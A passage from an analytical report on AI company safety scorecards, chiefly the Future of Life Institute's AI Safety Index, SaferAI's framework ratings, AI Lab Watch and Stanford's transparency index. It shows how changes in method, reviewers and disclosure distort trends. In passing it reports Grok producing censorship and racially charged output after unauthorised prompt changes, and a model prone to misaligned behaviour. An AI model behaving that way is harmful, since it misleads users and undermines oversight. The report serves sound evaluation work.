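| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much. If the graders had scored OpenAI one step higher for explaining which risks it left out, at 75% instead of 50%, OpenAI would have gained 1.25 points and matched or passed Anthropic.

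Averages also hide large differences within a dimension. Anthropic's 49% for governance includes 75% for having an executive responsible for risk management and 0% for having a management committee on risk. Scores on some criteria were low for nearly every company. No company got more than 10% for committing to look for previously unknown risks before release, and seven of the twelve got 0% for internal audit.

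The paper contains two conflicting sets of scores. In the main text, Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI and Meta 50% each for their commitments to halt development, but a table in the appendix gives OpenAI 25% and Meta 75%. This difference changes which company leads in risk analysis and evaluation. OpenAI leads by 28% to 27% in the main results, while Meta leads by 30% to 25% in the appendix. The detailed explanation of Meta's score supports the 50%, so the appendix table is probably an older version. Anyone who compares this edition with another without checking which set of scores they are using may mistake a correction for a change in a company's commitments.

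### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also asked how well a company would score if it copied the best framework text that any of the twelve had written on each criterion, and they call this score the peer ceiling. To reach it, a company would need, among other things, Anthropic's schedule for repeating its tests, G42's management committee on risk and OpenAI's board committee on safety.

The peer ceiling of 51% is almost three times the median. The researchers conclude that companies could write much stronger frameworks using commitments that already exist in the industry. This is a useful answer to a company that calls such commitments impractical, but it doesn't prove that one company could adopt all of them at once. The researchers acknowledge that a practice that works at one company may not work at another.

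The 51% also appears to contain an error. In risk analysis and evaluation, the best marks on individual criteria combine to 23% for setting a risk tolerance and 48% for putting it into operation, according to the appendix. SaferAI's weights then give:

0.35 × 23 + 0.65 × 48 = 39%

The published figure is 28%, which is simply OpenAI's score in that dimension. With 39%, the overall peer ceiling would be about 54%.

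The correction strengthens the researchers' main conclusion but weakens a smaller one, that the low ceiling in risk analysis is a sign that the industry had not yet developed robust methods there. At 39%, the ceiling would still be the lowest of the four, but it would be 22 points above the median instead of the published 11. Companies therefore have more to copy from one another in risk analysis than the paper suggests.

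The peer ceiling can mislead as a measure of progress over time, because it rises if a single company improves its text on one criterion, even if the other eleven weaken theirs. The median is a better guide to what a typical company promises.

### Why a good framework may not mean good practice

Because the researchers assess only documents, they may underrate a company that takes many precautions but writes little about them, or overrate one that writes well but doesn't follow through. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where companies usually report them.

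Amazon got the highest score for protecting models against theft, 74%, after filling nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI got 0% because it stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon may well have better security, but the difference in scores reflects how much each company wrote about its security.

SaferAI's defence is that companies should document these practices publicly, so a framework that omits them is inadequate even if the company does more in private. That is a reasonable standard for judging a framework, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a company has cut its testing.

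The researchers also score whether a company has a process, not how good that process is. A company can earn marks for defining a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, even if the threshold is so high that no model would reach it in time. It can earn marks for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacks the expertise to do it.

A company under competitive pressure could keep its process and lower its standards. Larkfield might still hold a safety review before every release but cut it from two weeks to two days. Unless the company's framework specified the length of the review, SaferAI's score would stay the same. Scores can also rise without making anyone safer. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

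### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and collected public information on what they were doing, whereas SaferAI's 2025 ratings covered only frameworks. His main concern was that powerful AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

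Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into categories and explained on the site that he weighted both by their current importance. In the planning category, he wanted companies to prepare for the possibility that dangerous capabilities would appear soon and that making AI safe would be difficult. Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14% and Microsoft 1%. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek got 0%.

His standard for security was even harder to meet. He wanted companies to prepare to protect their models and code from the world's most capable cyber institutions by the time AI greatly accelerated research. Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3%, and the other five companies 0%. Because scores cannot fall below 0%, these categories could show most companies improving but not getting worse.

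The word "currently" in his description of the weights also matters for comparisons over time. Suppose that Larkfield gets 60% for preventing misuse and 10% for security. If the two categories count equally, its total is 35%. A year later, the grader decides that security has become much more important and gives it 80% of the weight:

0.20 × 60 + 0.80 × 10 = 20%

Larkfield has done nothing differently, so the 15-point fall is no evidence that it cut its precautions.

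In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman announced on 26 May 2025 a new version of the scorecard and a separate website on companies' risk assessments. He wrote that he had redone the scorecard's content from scratch and considered it better and more up to date. Visitors could click on a company, a category or a single cell to see the information behind a score.

He was less happy with the scores. "I don't feel great about the numbers," he wrote, adding that he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* why the site then had so many numbers, the reply was that they were much better than nothing and much better than any existing substitute.

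Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but called it "silly" to base a score on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Presumably a company would get 100% by doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list to his satisfaction, so the percentage has little meaning apart from his list and his weights. Readers who share his priorities still get a quick summary of a large amount of evidence, but a score of 20% doesn't mean that a company has done a fifth of all the safety work it should do.

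An advantage of having one grader is that the scores cannot shift because somebody joined or left a panel. But he can still change his mind, and his scores are not averaged with anyone else's. The project also depended on his continuing to work on it. He stopped in September 2025, writing that he might return or pass the site on to someone else, so his scores do not cover the changes that companies made to their frameworks in 2026. The information he collected can still serve as a record of what was publicly known about each company in mid-2025.

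### The three methods compared

The Future of Life Institute's Index, which the Institute describes as biannual, is the only one of the three scorecards with a stated schedule. The table's dates for SaferAI are those of its ratings, and the other details come from its paper.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Companies' practices, promises and disclosure, plus benchmark results | The text of safety frameworks | Actions that could reduce catastrophic risk |
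| Evidence | Public material and a company survey | Published frameworks only | Public information |
| Who grades | Seven outside reviewers | Two SaferAI researchers, with two more reviewing the scores | Zach Stein-Perlman |
| Weights | Equal across domains; reviewers choose their own within each domain | Equal across dimensions; fixed for each criterion | Set by Stein-Perlman according to current importance |
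| Scale | Letters from F to A+, converted to 0–4.3 | Seven marks from 0 to 100%, combined into a percentage | 0–100% |
| Updates | Twice a year | October 2024, July 2025 and July 2026 | Launched April 2024, rebuilt May 2025, unmaintained since September 2025 |
| Published working | Evidence, average scores and some comments; individual grades are confidential | Marks, weights, quotations and reasoning for every criterion | Details behind each company's score in each category |

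## Making scores from different editions comparable

The average score in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026. This fall is weaker evidence that competition is eroding safety than it appears, because the July edition had one more company, two more indicators and a different group of reviewers. Comparing only the companies in both editions removes about two fifths of the fall.

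A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. List every edition with its date, companies, indicators, scale and reviewers.
2. Copy the numerical scores, not the letters or ranks.
3. Keep only the companies that appear in every edition under comparison. This makes a balanced panel.
4. Mark every change of method between editions.
5. Read the trend.

The trend comes last because it is easy to stop looking for changes of method once the numbers fit the story.

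### The four editions

The institute has used the same scale throughout, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Nearly everything else has changed at least once.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's name for it | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| Evidence up to | 27 November 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
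| New company | – | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reviewers who joined | – | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Sharon Li, Yi Zeng | Robert Trager |
| Reviewers who left | – | Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh | None | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jessica Newman |

The Future of Life Institute's website dates the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), to November 2024, but the report itself is dated 11 December. For most purposes, the evidence date matters more than either. The December 2025 edition does not cover Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so nobody can use it to study how those releases affected safety. The gaps between evidence dates are uneven, at about seven months, then four and a half, then seven again.

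In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute thanked Trager for joining and called the group largely unchanged, but didn't mention that two people had left. A reader has to compare the lists of names to fill in the row on departures.

### Scores instead of letters and ranks

Z.ai appears in the first two editions under its old name, Zhipu AI. The institute did not calculate the averages at the bottom of the table.

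| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
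| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 | – |
| **Average of all companies** | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 | −0.28 |
| **Average of the six in every edition** | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 | −0.11 |

In the July 2026 scorecard, the institute prints an arrow beside each company whose letter grade has changed. OpenAI gets a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud nearly four times as much, but neither gets an arrow because their letter grades stayed the same.

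Ranks are worse, because a company's rank depends on everyone else's score. The institute's press release for the July 2025 edition, by Hardin (2025), has the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. Google DeepMind had in fact improved from 1.55 to 1.76. OpenAI had simply improved more. Similarly, Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth in July 2026 while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. In December only 0.19 points had separated fourth place from eighth, so even small changes could have reshuffled those companies. (xAI's change was large, but the ranks don't show that.)

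Reporting scores to two decimal places can suggest more precision than they have. In the first edition, the institute published numerical scores for each domain, so anyone can check the overall averages. Four of the six averages are right, but Zhipu's domain scores average 1.125, not the published 1.11, and Meta's average 0.67, not 0.65. These discrepancies are small, but they are more than half the size of OpenAI's latest change.

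### Keeping the same companies

Eight companies appear in both of the last two editions. Their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and Mistral's low score accounts for the rest of the fall to 1.27. With unrounded averages:

−0.28 (all companies) = −0.16 (the same eight) − 0.12 (Mistral's entry)

About four fifths of the 0.16 fall in the average came from xAI and DeepSeek, which together lost 1.07 of the 1.31 points that the eight companies lost between them. The average for the other six fell by only 0.04.

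Each new company has lowered the average by coming last in its first edition. When DeepSeek was added in July 2025, the plain average rose by only 0.15, while the average for the original six companies rose by 0.32.

This is more than a minor problem because the Future of Life Institute chooses companies for the Index partly by how good their models are. For the first edition, it chose the companies it expected to build the most powerful models by 2025. For the December 2025 edition, it started from the ten best-performing models on the leaderboard LMArena (now called Arena), and kept Meta for one more edition although Meta's models had fallen behind. Mistral may have been included because of the regional rule that the institute added in 2026.

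Entry to the Index is therefore tied to competition. Suppose three new companies catch up with the leaders in one year, making competition fiercer. The newcomers have had less time to hire safety researchers and write policies, so they score badly and the average falls. A chart of competition against average scores would then show the pattern expected if competition were eroding safety, even if no company had cut any precautions.

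A balanced panel, which includes only the companies scored in every edition, removes this effect but leaves out newcomers. An industry with more careless companies may well be more dangerous for the public. That is a reasonable worry, but it is about which companies are in the industry, not about safety erosion.

The panel also can't correct for companies that never enter or that drop out. The Future of Life Institute excluded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build very powerful AI, because it had not released a frontier model. A company that held its models back for two years of extra testing could fall down the leaderboard and be dropped from the Index. The panel would then consist of the companies that had kept up their pace of releases, and it would make the industry look less careful than it was. No company has left the Index so far, so dropping out is a problem for future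 editions.

### Marking changes of method

The biggest break is between the first and second editions. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, and a domain's indicators could change even if their number did not. Risk Assessment had six in both editions, but only four carried over. The institute dropped the indicators on researchers' access to released models and on forecasts made before training. It added one on how companies draw out a model's dangerous capabilities in tests and another on whether outsiders review the company's own evaluations.

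Safety Frameworks went from eight indicators in the first edition to four broad ones. One of the original eight, "Conditional pauses", was devoted to pause commitments and was worth 1/48 of the overall score with even weights. By the time companies weakened those commitments, reviewers had to consider them under broader headings.

The instructions changed too. In the 2024 grading sheets, the institute told reviewers to hold industry leaders and larger companies to a higher standard, and said it would add a third of a grade step to the scores of xAI and Zhipu. It later dropped the bonus for simplicity, after reviewers had graded with that information. The institute also lowered a company's Transparency & Communication score by one grade step if the company didn't engage with the survey, which would lower its overall score by about 0.05 points. In later editions, answering the survey was an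 indicator and the standards were the same for companies of every size. The leaders' large gains in July 2025 may be partly due to these changes.

The next break is smaller, but it could still mislead a reader who follows single domains. The institute replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attack with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. It says it kept 32 of 34 earlier indicators, but its published lists show that it kept 31 of 33.

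The institute also moved lobbying from Governance & Accountability to Information Sharing, which cut the indicator's share of the overall score from 1/30 to 1/60. Google DeepMind's grade then rose from D to C- in Governance & Accountability and fell from B to C in Information Sharing, although the institute credited the company with becoming more transparent. Reviewers had criticised its lobbying against state laws, so moving the indicator would have raised the first grade and lowered the second. It is unclear how much the move contributed, because Google DeepMind also shared new details of its whistleblowing policy.

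The last two editions are the easiest pair to compare because they share 35 indicators. The latest edition added two, on safety incidents and military use, to the Current Harms domain. These seem likely to lower scores, so that domain may have caused the fall. To check this, the table converts the letter grades of the eight continuing companies into numbers and averages the changes.

| Domain | Indicators, December to July | Average change |
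|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6, unchanged | −0.59 |
| Governance & Accountability | 4, unchanged | −0.41 |
| Information Sharing | 10, unchanged | −0.30 |
| Current Harms | 7 to 9 | +0.08 |
| Existential Safety | 4, unchanged | +0.08 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4, unchanged | +0.11 |

These figures are rough because the institute rounds letter grades down, so a fall from D to F may look bigger than it was. But they average −0.17, close to the true change of −0.16. Current Harms went up slightly, so the new indicators do not explain the fall, which came entirely from domains whose lists of indicators had not changed. The remaining possible causes are changes in practice, disclosure, the reviewers and the survey's questions.

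### Grading drift in Risk Assessment

The drop in Risk Assessment grades looks like weaker evidence of erosion when compared with the earlier editions. Without that comparison, it would look like the best evidence in the Index, because Risk Assessment fell more than any other domain and is the closest to what companies actually do. Anthropic and OpenAI both went from B to C+.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
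|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D | F |

The December 2025 edition is the outlier. Six of seven companies scored higher in it than in July, and six of eight scored lower in the next edition. Anthropic has received a C+ in every edition except December 2025.

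More generous grading in December would explain both why almost every grade rose in the second half of 2025 and why grades fell in 2026. Competitive pressure could make many companies test less at the same time, but if it caused the fall, it should also have eased while grades were rising, which is hard to believe. More disclosure might explain the rise, since the institute noted that xAI and Z.ai had shared more about their risk assessments, but it would not explain the fall.

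DeepSeek's Risk Assessment grade rose from F in July 2025 to D in December 2025 without an obvious change in testing. The December edition assessed R1, a model released in January 2025, before either edition, and advised the company to establish a risk-assessment process and run basic evaluations. DeepSeek may have disclosed more about R1 between the two editions. But December was also the first edition in which the institute explained Chinese regulation to reviewers, and they praised several practices that Chinese law requires. Reviewers still had that explanation in July 2026, but the institute remarked that DeepSeek's rating largely reflected the regulatory environment and not the company's own leadership on safety.

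The July 2026 survey's new question about outside testers' ties may also help explain Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower scores. A company that answered it honestly could lose marks for an arrangement that had existed for years. OpenAI's offer to pay its testers is one possible example. Anthropic's sheet gives no details of such ties, so it could only have lost marks for the missing details. The new question is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because reviewers had already complained in December that outside evaluators were not truly independent, and Google DeepMind, which also answered the July survey, kept its C+.

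The grading sheets for the two editions are the right place to look for the cause. A reader can go through them one indicator at a time and sort the differences:

| Difference between the sheets | Likely cause of a lower grade |
|---|---|
| The company ran a test for the earlier model but not for the later one | Practice |
| The later sheet has an answer to a question that nobody asked before | Question |
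| The company published fewer details of the same test | Disclosure |
| The tests and details match | Strictness, or a more capable model that needs more testing |

Human uplift trials belong in the last row. Anthropic's lack of one in July 2026 does not by itself explain its lower grade, because the institute had already reported in December that the company's latest round of assessments lacked a trial, and Anthropic still got a B. In its key findings for July 2026, the institute does not name any test that Anthropic or OpenAI had dropped since December, and it praises OpenAI's "broader evaluation suite". On this evidence, a change in grading is more likely than a cut in testing, though a decline on some other indicator remains possible.

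New reviewers could have caused part of the change. If three people grade the domain, the minimum in December 2025, replacing one with someone whose grade differs by a full letter moves the domain score by 0.33, enough to turn a B into a C+. If seven people grade it, the same replacement moves the score by 0.14.

The written standards have also changed. In 2024, a C in Risk Assessment meant a serious effort "with notable limitations", which describes only how well a company examines its risks. The July 2026 standards also mention serious harms, so a company could now lose marks for what its model does, even if it tests the model well.

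Comparing sheets can also reveal a decline that doesn't show in the grades. In 2024, Anthropic's sheet listed a biology trial with 30 participants, some with access to Claude and some with only Google. Meta's sheet listed a hacking challenge with 62 of its own staff and a separate exercise in planning chemical and biological attacks. In July 2026, none of the nine companies had an uplift trial for its flagship model, yet the Risk Assessment grades for Anthropic (C+) and Meta (D+) were the same as in 2024. The lack of trials is a better lead for investigating erosion than the fall from B to C+, but it still needs careful interpretation because Anthropic had two trials on the earlier Opus 4.6.

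### Reading the trend

At face value, scores for the six companies included in every edition rose from 1.25 to 1.74 over three editions, then fell to 1.63. The first rise deserves the least weight because so much of the method changed at the same time. The latest fall is easier to interpret, but grading in the previous edition may have been unusually lenient.

Moving the starting point back by one edition changes the result. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the average score of the seven companies included in both editions rose from 1.40 to 1.47. Six of the seven scored higher, while xAI's score fell by 0.58. An honest account gives both comparisons, because choosing only one starting point can make the scores show either decline (from December 2025) or progress (from July 2025).

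The leaders' scores fit neither explanation well. Anthropic's score has stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 for three editions. It rose by 0.03 in December even though the institute recorded that the company had got worse in two ways: the uplift trial was missing, and the company had shifted towards training on users' conversations by default.

xAI's decline is the most consistent, since the company scored lower in July 2026 than in either 2025 edition. Some of that may reflect its failure to answer the survey. It is also one company, and with so few companies an average that depends on one or two of them is statistically fragile.

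### When the scope changes

SaferAI's ratings are the clearest example of a misleading comparison, because SaferAI changed what it rated between editions. In October 2024 it considered all of a company's public documents, but in 2025 it considered only the company's safety framework. TIME reported in July 2025 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower than in the previous ratings, but the lower scores don't necessarily mean that their risk management had got worse.

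Suppose Larkfield ran a careful biology trial in 2024 and described it in a model card, but its framework doesn't mention such trials. The trial earns marks under the old rules but none under the new ones, so Larkfield's rating falls even though it runs the same trial again. The change lowers ratings most for companies that do a lot of safety work their frameworks don't mention. SaferAI also replaced its five-point scale with percentages. This is a smaller problem because a grade out of five can be converted into a percentage, whereas no conversion can make up for documents the new rules exclude.

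The set of companies rated and the scoring method can also change together. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their main models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI scored 14. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers also added indicators and raised the standard for what counts as useful disclosure. Companies also engaged less with the researchers. A balanced panel, which includes only companies rated in both editions, would remove the effect of adding new companies, but the stricter criteria would still affect the scores.

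The World Bank had the same problem with *Doing Business*, its annual ranking of around 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Chile's rank fell during Michelle Bachelet's presidency, and her opponents could cite the ranking against her. In January 2018 the bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, said that changes in method, not worse business conditions, had caused the fall, and he apologised to Chile. *Doing Business* had a far larger staff than any AI scorecard has, and its readers still mistook changes in method for changes in business conditions.

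### Rescoring and overlapping editions

The most direct remedy is to grade the old evidence again under the new rules. The institute publishes its grading sheets, so it could give the December 2025 sheets to the July 2026 reviewers. The change in a score would then split into two parts:

change in score = (new score − rescored old evidence) + (rescored old evidence − old score)

A company's score can change between editions because the evidence changed or because the grading did. Suppose OpenAI's Risk Assessment score fell from 3.0 to 2.4, which is compatible with its published letter grades, and the new reviewers would have given the December evidence 2.5. Stricter grading would then account for 0.5 of the fall, and changes in practice or disclosure would account for only 0.1.

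Reviewers who rescore the companies will recognise the models and may judge old precautions by what happened later. They would also have to ignore the July answers to questions that the institute first asked in 2026, because the December sheets have no answers to compare them with. But the exercise need not be large. Rescoring only Risk Assessment would take eight grades from each reviewer.

Outsiders can do some of this for SaferAI's scores. Its 2025 marks and weights are public, so anyone can apply one set of weights to the marks from two editions if the criteria match and both sets of marks are available. This is impossible with the AI Safety Index because reviewers grade whole domains, so nobody can, for example, remove military use from Current Harms and recalculate the score.

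The institute could avoid that problem by grading twice whenever it adds indicators. In July 2026, for example, it could have asked reviewers for two grades in Current Harms, one with the new indicators and one without. The grade without them would be comparable with the December 2025 grade, and the other would start a new series. Statisticians do much the same when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

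Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have served as reviewers in all four editions. If the institute published the average of their grades in the domains that all of these reviewers had graded each time, readers could compare companies' scores over time without the effect of changes in the panel, and individual grades would stay confidential.

That would still not show whether the four graders had become stricter. To test this, the institute could slip the same file on an invented company, such as Larkfield, into every edition. If Larkfield's grade fell from B to C+, the entire drop would be due to the graders.

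## Separating what companies do from what they disclose

A company's score could change because it published more or less about the same work, even if the same reviewers graded the same indicators equally strictly each time. For the lowest-scoring companies in the AI Safety Index, how little they disclose may determine the grade. In July 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all got an F in Risk Assessment. In the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet, the entry under tests for biological and chemical risk is "not mentioned" for three of them, and for Z.ai it is only a note that evaluation details are missing. Any of the four may still have run such tests.

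On its web page for the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) named limited disclosure as a cause of the widest gaps between the three leading companies and the rest.

### How much of the score depends on disclosure

Some indicators reward disclosure itself. Anthropic gets credit for publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. If Anthropic took the page down, Claude would behave the same, but the company would deserve a lower mark. Other indicators reward a practice that graders can see only if somebody reveals it, such as a human uplift trial. But outsiders can run the four sets of safety benchmarks on a model without asking what its developer does internally.

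The table sorts all 37 indicators this way, using the definitions in the July 2026 edition. The institute does not sort them itself. The last row assumes that reviewers weight the indicators within each domain equally.

| Domain | Disclosure itself | Practice that someone has to reveal | Measured from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capability evaluations, uplift trials, independent review, outside testing, bug bounties | – |
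| Current Harms | – | Fine-tuning safeguards, watermarks, privacy, safety incidents, military use | HELM Safety, HELM AIR, TrustLLM, Center for AI Safety benchmarks |
| Safety Frameworks | Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance | – | – |
| Existential Safety | Published strategy, published safety research | Monitoring of internal use, support for outside researchers | – |
| Governance & Accountability | Openness of whistleblowing policy | Company structure, quality of whistleblowing policy, reporting culture | – |
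| Information Sharing | System prompts, behaviour specifications, G7 reporting, EU Code, Seoul commitments, survey, superintelligence statement, incident reporting, openness about extreme risks | Lobbying and other policy work | – |
| **Indicators** | 17 (46%) | 16 (43%) | 4 (11%) |
| **Share of overall score** | 47% | 46% | 7% |

Some of these placements are debatable. The framework indicators are in the first group because reviewers grade a published text, regardless of whether the company follows it. Journalists, courts or employees often reveal information about safety incidents, military contracts, lobbying and reporting culture, so companies have less control over that evidence. These four indicators make up about 10% of the overall score. Even if they were moved to the last column, companies would still control most of the evidence behind 83% of their score.

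The benchmarks' share was larger in December 2025, at 9.5%, before the institute added two indicators to Current Harms. Benchmarks measure how a model behaves, not how carefully the company tested it or whether the company would delay a release. The part of the Index that depends least on disclosure therefore provides little evidence about the precautions that competition is supposed to erode.

### Who answered the survey

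The Future of Life Institute's survey offers a rough test of how much disclosure matters, because two companies changed whether they answered it between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered in December. In July, Meta joined them, while xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition.

| Answered in December 2025? | Answered in July 2026? | Change in overall score | Average change |
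|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Meta +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Yes | No | xAI −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Yes | Yes | Anthropic −0.01, OpenAI −0.03, Google DeepMind −0.07, Z.ai −0.24 | −0.09 |
| No | No | Alibaba Cloud −0.11, DeepSeek −0.55 | −0.33 |

A simple way to estimate the survey's effect is to compare Meta and xAI with companies that made the same choice about answering in December but didn't switch. xAI, which stopped answering, did 0.43 points worse than the companies that answered both times. Meta, which started answering, did 0.55 points better than the two that never answered. On these figures, answering adds about half a point to a company's score, which would explain most of xAI's fall.

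The problem with this estimate is DeepSeek, which answered neither survey and still lost 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI. Alibaba Cloud also answered neither survey but lost only 0.11 points. Their losses therefore differed by 0.44 points, which is about as large as the effect that the comparison seemed to find.

The domain grades also weaken the survey as an explanation. Going from an A to an F on the survey indicator would lower the overall score by only 0.07 points, so any larger effect has to come from what the answers contain. Nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing, so a company that stops answering should lose the most points in Governance & Accountability. xAI fell from D to F in that domain, but so did DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai had answered both times.

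The survey explanation fits the Information Sharing grades better. xAI's grade fell from C to D, a drop of about one point, and the survey indicator could account for up to 0.4 points of that drop. Meta's grade rose from D- to D+, and the same indicator could account for much of that gain. But Meta's grade for Safety Frameworks also rose, and reviewers grade that domain mainly on published text.

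Companies also choose whether to answer a scorecard's questions, and the reasons for that choice may affect safety too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to risk after its leadership changed. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and a company without one may have nobody to fill in a long form about safety. If so, the missing answers and any weaker safety practices have the same cause. A researcher who raised xAI's score to make up for the missing answers would then hide some of the erosion they were looking for.

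The institute could measure the effect much better than outsiders can. It highlights survey answers in its grading sheets, so it could delete them and have a few reviewers grade every company on the public record alone. Comparing the two sets of grades would show how much the survey answers changed the grades.

### Which way disclosure bends the score

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, runs ten kinds of safety test on its model and publishes six. The table shows two ways the following year could go.

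| | Tests run | Tests published |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 6 |
| Second year, with less disclosure | 10 | 3 |
| Second year, with more disclosure | 7 | 7 |

When a grader relies on published tests, a change in disclosure can look like a decline in safety testing or hide a real one. In the version where Larkfield publishes less, its testing appears to fall by half, although the company has cut nothing. In the version where it publishes more, its testing appears to improve slightly, although it has dropped three tests.

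New disclosure can also lower a score by revealing bad practice, such as OpenAI's late outside testing. But reviewers sometimes reward a company for admitting a problem, as when they praised Alibaba Cloud for reporting how prone its model was to misaligned behaviour. The effect of disclosure on a score may depend on whether the reviewer is grading the company's conduct or its openness.

Reviewers also disagree about how to interpret missing information. Some found little to evaluate in Governance & Accountability for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

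A company may even disclose more because something has gone wrong. In February and May 2025, unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt led the chatbot to censor political content and then to make racially charged statements. xAI responded to these two failures of internal control by publishing its prompts, which was useful to outsiders and counts in the company's favour under system prompt transparency.

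### Stanford's index of disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure rather than safety. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering how a company builds a model, what the model is like and what happens after release. A company can get the point for disclosing its energy use even if that use is high.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the method has changed over three editions.

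| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Evidence | Public information that the researchers found | Reports that companies submitted | 7 company reports, 6 prepared by the researchers |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Agreement between two scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

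The last row shows a useful check that the AI Safety Index lacks. Two researchers score every indicator separately before they discuss their disagreements, so readers know how often two people applying the same rules reach the same score.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest edition, but the averages can't establish the decline in its title because the criteria changed. Under the stricter criteria, a company has to list the capabilities that it specifically trained its language model to have, whereas saying that the model was capable of "text generation" used to earn a point. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources, for example, and can usually earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

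Some companies did become more secretive, regardless of the changes in method. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. This is better evidence of a decline in disclosure than the fall in the average score, because the same company stopped publishing the same facts.

Participation is as hard to interpret here as it is in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. Among companies that submitted reports in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Not submitting a report may well lower a company's score, but clearly not by the same amount for every company.

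Companies also had ordinary reasons for not taking part. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did not take part and went unscored. One said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Neither reason is much evidence about safety, and xAI could have had a similarly ordinary reason for not answering the Future of Life Institute's survey.

Finally, "undisclosed" can simply mean that nobody found the document. For the six companies without their own reports, the researchers searched by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. A score can therefore rise because the graders searched harder. The Future of Life Institute's staff also search public records for every company, so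 their sheets probably have similar gaps.

### Writing to the rubric

A rubric lists what graders look for. Once a company has seen the rubric, the easiest way to raise its score is often to write something down.

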